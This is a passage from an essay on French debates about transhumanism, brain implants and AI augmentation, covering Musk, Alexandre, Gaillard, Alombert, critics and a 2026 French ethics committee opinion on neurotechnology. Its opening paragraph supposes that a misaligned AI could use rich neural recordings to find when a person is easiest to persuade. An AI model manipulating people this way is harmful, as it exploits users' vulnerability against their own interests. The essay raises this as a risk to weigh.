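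A close link could also make a bad AI more dangerous. Jiang points out that richer recordings can pick up attention, tiredness, emotion and actions that a person is still considering. A bad AI could use this information, which might otherwise help the person, to find the moment when she is easiest to persuade. An implant would also widen the imbalance in understanding that Mallard expects.

Musk could answer that after a true merger there is no separate AI left to fear, just as people don't fear their own cortex, which in his account serves the limbic system despite being more intelligent. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither can survive without the other. An AI can run on computers all over the world and doesn't depend on any particular person's survival.

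Timing is another difficulty. Laurent Alexandre predicts that AI will outdo nearly everyone by about 2027. Neuralink took almost three years to reach about 30 participants. Even if that number grew tenfold every year, it would reach 3,000 only in late 2028, and the several years of safe use that Musk sets as a condition would come after that. If superhuman AI arrives anywhere near 2027, people will have to make it safe before they can merge with it.

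Even if many people merged with machines, other AI systems would still run without a human attached. Those systems wouldn't have to wait for a person to think, so a company in a hurry would have a reason to prefer them. Keeping people involved would require a rule that humans must approve important decisions, despite the delay. A government could impose that rule on AI systems today, with people approving decisions by keyboard.

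## Where Mallard stands in French debates on transhumanism

In the texts found so far, neither Mallard nor anyone else calls him a transhumanist. French authors who debate transhumanism don't seem to have responded to him either. Mariscal's critique comes closest, but it concerns salaried work. The only way to place Mallard in the debate is therefore to compare his positions with those of its participants.

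### The case for enhancement

The Association française transhumaniste, also known as Technoprog, is a group of French activists who want people to be free to enhance themselves, with social safeguards so that enhancement doesn't become a privilege of the rich. Critics of transhumanism often overlook the group and treat the movement as an import from Silicon Valley.

Safeguards of this kind do more to make enhancement affordable than to protect people from pressure to accept it. If the health service offered a free memory implant, more lawyers would have one, and a lawyer who refused it would have to compete with them. The association could answer that people who never learn to use a computer are also at a disadvantage, and hardly anyone wants to ban computers for that reason. That is a fair point, but a person can switch off a computer, and surgery is much harder to undo.

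Laurent Alexandre's argument is harsher. In *L'Europe face à l'intelligence artificielle*, published in Revue Politique et Parlementaire, he says that AI is about to overtake the human brain and will marginalise a large part of the population. He calls this a gigantic "gilet-jaunisation", after the yellow-vest protesters of 2018, and expects it to push parents into accepting embryo selection and brain implants like Musk's. In his own article for Worldcrunch, *Plugged in*, he predicts that schools will become "trans-humanist" and that modifying pupils' brains will seem normal. He thinks the state must become an "intelligence manager" and ensure that silicon and biological brains coexist in harmony. A reviewer of one of his books for Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, said he seemed, at least for the moment, to prefer genetic selection, which the reviewer called a eugenic solution.

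Embryo selection is far too slow for this purpose. An embryo chosen today would be born in 2027, the year Alexandre expects AI to outdo nearly everyone, and would turn 18 in 2045. Selection also happens only once, before birth, while AI systems keep improving.

Mallard would do better to argue from inequality between people. An article on ChatGPT in Revue Politique et Parlementaire quotes Franck Ramus of the École normale supérieure, who says that the most socially disadvantaged people are on average also the most genetically disadvantaged. The article concludes that France should break this "neurogenetic determinism" by 2050, and predicts a "droit opposable à l'intelligence", a right to intelligence that citizens could enforce against the state. If enhancement went first to the most disadvantaged, it could narrow the gap between people even if nobody caught up with AI.

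That argument still needs a technique that works and a good measure of what it improves. Professor Stanislas Lyonnet, quoted in CNRS Le Journal, objects that IQ measures only logical and mathematical abstraction and verbal ability, which make up one aspect of intelligence. According to *La Guerre des Intelligences* (2018), a review in the medical journal Hegel, Alexandre's book gives readers a solid basis for thinking about how human intelligence develops, but his ideas about the future are very personal and based on hypotheses.

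### Gaillard's comparison with writing

The psychiatrist Raphaël Gaillard, a member of the Académie française, thinks people have already merged with one technology, writing. In an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, he says that writing augmented each human being with the knowledge of all the others. People stored what they knew in books, which he calls the first external hard drive, and took it back in by reading. This carried some risk, and he cites Emma Bovary and Don Quixote as readers whom novels led astray. But he considers it a great success, and suggests that it prepares people for joining with AI. The catalogue of the Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense, the defence ministry's digital libraries, describes his aim as making this "hybridisation" succeed rather than competing with AI. Alexandre, by contrast, sees keeping up with AI as the whole purpose of augmentation.

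Gaillard expects to pay a high price for it. He regards mental disorders as bugs that come with a brain as complex as the human one, so he thinks that enhancing it further will make them more common. According to Futuribles' *L'Homme augmenté* (2024), a review of his book, he foresees some people reaching new heights and others becoming "zombies" who can't cope with all the new functions. He also worries that:

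- interfaces will be too expensive for all but a few people, which could cause social disorder;
- companies will go bankrupt and leave people with implants that nobody maintains;
- a device will improve one sense and leave the others behind, as an artificial retina would.

The worry about bankruptcy applies to patients today, but the forecast about mental illness is much more speculative because there are no healthy people with brain implants to study.

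The philosopher Anne Alombert gives a less optimistic reading of the same history in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025), an essay for the online review La Vie des idées. She cites Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which the god Theuth offers writing to the king of Egypt as a remedy for memory. The king replies that people who rely on it will stop exercising their memories and will repeat things they haven't understood. Plato calls writing a *pharmakon*, which means both remedy and poison. Alombert concludes that there is no pure augmentation, because every gain in ability brings a loss. She argues that people who use ChatGPT hand over expression as well as memory, and risk losing the ability to put things in their own words.

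The philosopher and psychoanalyst Miguel Benasayag makes a similar point about the brain. In *Le vivant est irréductible*, an interview by Cognard, Kayser and Perraut Soliveres, he says that taxi drivers who constantly use satellite navigation lose tissue in the brain areas that handle mapping.

Gaillard can accept much of this. He wants medical students to learn facts and rank them by importance before they rely on AI, because he thinks they still benefit from having learned facts they later forget. He also thinks how people use AI matters a great deal. Students who write up a patient's case and then ask an AI to criticise it still get the practice they would miss if the AI wrote it.

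His comparison is weaker on ownership. Unlike a printed book, an AI service can record what its reader does and change its text to keep her reading. Alombert blames the technology less than the near-monopolies that run it, and offers Wikipedia as an alternative because its contributors debate and check the text openly.

### The critics

The article in CNRS Le Journal, which carries a notice that it doesn't represent the CNRS's position, criticizes the science. It argues that to copy a mind into a machine, researchers would have to know how the brain works and what makes one person's brain different from another's. Biologists currently have no explanation for how a brain becomes a particular self, so better AI wouldn't remove the main obstacle. The article also accuses transhumanists of running an "economy of promises", in which investors are told to expect the end of disease and eternal youth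 in return for a lot of money.

The biological objection works well against immortality and mind uploading, but it has much less force against modest enhancement, such as a drug that helped a healthy person concentrate for an extra hour. The article's view of AI is also dated, since its example of a machine beating a person is the game of Go, but the objection doesn't depend on that view.

Two philosophers, Jean-Michel Besnier and Olivier Rey, would object even if the technology worked, because both think people should accept human limits instead of treating them as defects to repair. Besnier (2023) addressed the subject in a talk on posthumanism. In his 2012 book *L'Homme simplifié*, he had argued that people who deal with machines all day simplify themselves to suit them, giving the example of a caller pressing the star key for an automated telephone service. Language models weaken that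 example because they can handle ordinary, untidy speech.

Rey makes a useful distinction in Institut Diderot's *L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2020). People have so far used technology to act on the outside world, whereas transhumanists would also use it to change human beings themselves. Mallard's assistants belong to the first use. Gaillard would probably reply that the distinction isn't sharp, since learning to read changes the brain too.

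The best reply to both philosophers is that medicine has been pushing back human limits for centuries, so they need to explain which limits people should keep. Someone can accept that they will die and still want a good memory at ninety.

Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble group that campaigns against new technologies, sees transhumanism as a new eugenics and the conflict over it as one between humans and "inhumans". In *Trois jours chez les transhumanistes*, the group mocks the claim that a man with a hammer is already "un processus transhumaniste". The claim deserves the mockery, because a definition that includes hammers covers all of human history. Nobody could sensibly oppose transhumanism in that sense, but that doesn't help anyone decide whether to accept a brain implant. "Augmented humanity" in the broad sense has the same problem.

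The charge of eugenics fits some proposals better than others. France's national ethics committee for health and the life sciences, the CCNE, addressed it in 2021 and again in *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026). The committee holds that transhumanism isn't eugenics, because its improvements aren't inherited. It warns, however, that the movement could set up one model of a "better" human, defined by performance, and leave less room for other ways of being human. The argument about inheritance applies to implants and drugs, but not to the embryo selection that Alexandre discusses.

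Alombert also objects to the word "intelligence". She argues that talk of intelligent machines and machine learning attributes human mental abilities to devices, and that such metaphors are found throughout transhumanism, which she calls Silicon Valley's main ideology. She cites the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who said in 1980 that this language hides the people who make the decisions behind an anonymous machine. Mallard uses such language when he writes that an assistant "will not hesitate" to drop a disappointing firm. The assistant will be following rules that a company has set.

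But changing the words wouldn't change what the machines can do. Software that does a lawyer's research threatens her income whether or not anybody calls it intelligent. Alombert also claims that language models systematically eliminate anything new because they calculate the most probable text. This is hard to reconcile with AI's success in mathematics, which Alexandre cites.

### What the ethics committees concluded

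The CCNE wrote its 2026 opinion jointly with the CCNEN, its counterpart for digital technology. Both committees adopted the text in February. They advise and don't legislate, but they want neurotechnology on the agenda for the next revision of the bioethics law and a fresh assessment about every five years. Their main recommendations on non-medical use, neural data and consent are these:

- **Implants.** The law should ban invasive devices outside validated medical uses. A French doctor who implanted one in a healthy person, however insistently that person asked, would already risk prosecution.
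- **Stimulators worn outside the head.** Regulators should treat all of them as medical devices and control online sales. The currents and magnetic fields enter the skull even though the device doesn't.
- **Neural data.** All data on the structure or activity of the nervous system should count as sensitive personal data that may identify someone. Devices should preferably process it locally, and nobody should use it for commercial targeting or to feed recommendation algorithms.
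- **Consent.** Companies should obtain explicit consent for any non-medical use. In medicine, patients should have to agree before anyone reuses their data, whereas the European rules assume agreement unless they object.
- **Work.** Using neural data to hire, assess, promote, punish or dismiss employees should count as discrimination.
- **Money.** The law should ban devices that turn brain activity into purchases, bets or investments.
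- **Minors.** Children and adolescents should not use neurotechnology except for medical reasons or in research.

The ban on purchases bears most directly on Mallard's forecasts, because it would block a combination of two of them. For example, a woman might think about changing her electricity supplier, and her headset would pick up the signal and her assistant would sign the new contract. The committees fear that such a device could act on a decision before she was fully conscious of making it. Brain activity can also reflect the beginning of an action that she would then have called off. The ban wouldn't apply if she told the assistant out loud to switch supplier.

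CCNE and its partner also discuss transhumanism, and call the complete hybridisation of human and machine science fiction. They point out that researchers still struggle to build simple sensory prostheses, so no one is likely to send large amounts of information into a brain soon. They reject the popular idea that people use only a small part of their brains, and think Neuralink's slogan about unlocking human potential draws on it. Boosting one mental function might also weaken others. They advise against the phrase "using a computer by thought" unless the writer explains it, because it suggests magical powers. Mallard uses this kind of phrase in his chapter title on technologies controlled by thought.

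A transhumanist could object that surgeons already operate on healthy people for cosmetic reasons. The committees answer that the benefit of enhancing a healthy brain is very uncertain at best, while the risks are largely unknown. That is a strong reason for a ban in 2026. It would weaken if an implant proved safe in thousands of patients and clearly improved their memory, and the committees would then have to rely more on their other arguments. One is that users could come to feel that a device is part of their body and suffer if the supplier withdrew it. Another is that fashion can pressure people to use a device even if it does nothing.

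The deputy Patrick Hetzel gave similar advice in a parliamentary note on neurotechnology. He urged vigilance towards the transhumanist project and wrote that these technologies must first of all heal and repair.

### Mallard, Alexandre and Gaillard

Mallard and Alexandre both think AI will strip qualified people of their advantage, and both tell their audiences to hurry. But Alexandre has argued for changing brains and selecting embryos, and nothing in the public record shows Mallard arguing for either. DN-Africa lists creativity, adaptability and critical thinking as the qualities Mallard considers essential, and people can work on all three without surgery.

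Alexandre's more recent advice is much closer to Mallard's. De Pape's *Laurent Alexandre*, an interview about a book Alexandre wrote with Olivier Babeau, reports his view that the diploma has lost its value and that young people should teach themselves, take very short courses and master AI tools. This suggests that implants have little place in his advice to young people now, though it doesn't mean he has given up on them.

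Mallard clearly welcomes enhancement in the broad sense. His view of changing the body or brain is unknown, although his last chapter covers some of the same ground as Gaillard's book. Gaillard discusses coffee, Ritalin, amphetamines and psychedelics. He considers psychedelics useful against deep depression but warns that chemical enhancement is risky. The two men differ more sharply over expertise. Mallard's chapter title describes empathy and attention sweeping it away. Gaillard thinks a doctor needs solid medical knowledge to use AI well, and must also be able to turn a patient's life and illness into a coherent story.

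Mallard and Alexandre both tend to treat change as inevitable. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *À propos de l'intelligence artificielle* objects to this, arguing that constant media talk about AI's drawbacks and benefits serves to impose AI as an accomplished fact. The group is right that people still have a choice, at least about implants, since French doctors can't legally put them in healthy people. Alexandre could reply that other countries will allow them and France will fall behind. But a ban on implants doesn't slow AI, so it doesn't affect Mallard's forecast about jobs.

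They disagree most over who should decide. Alexandre gives the choice to parents and a large role to the state. Gaillard wants doctors to keep a balance between new technology and a humanist idea of the person. The ethics committees want the law to set limits first and leave individuals to consent within them. Mallard addresses the individual reader, and the sources don't mention him giving parliament a role.

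That makes consent a particular problem for him. The committees warn that an employee's agreement to wear a brain-monitoring device is never free of incentives and unspoken rules, and they want employers to consult staff representatives first. Mallard's platform workers would face the same incentives but have no staff representatives.
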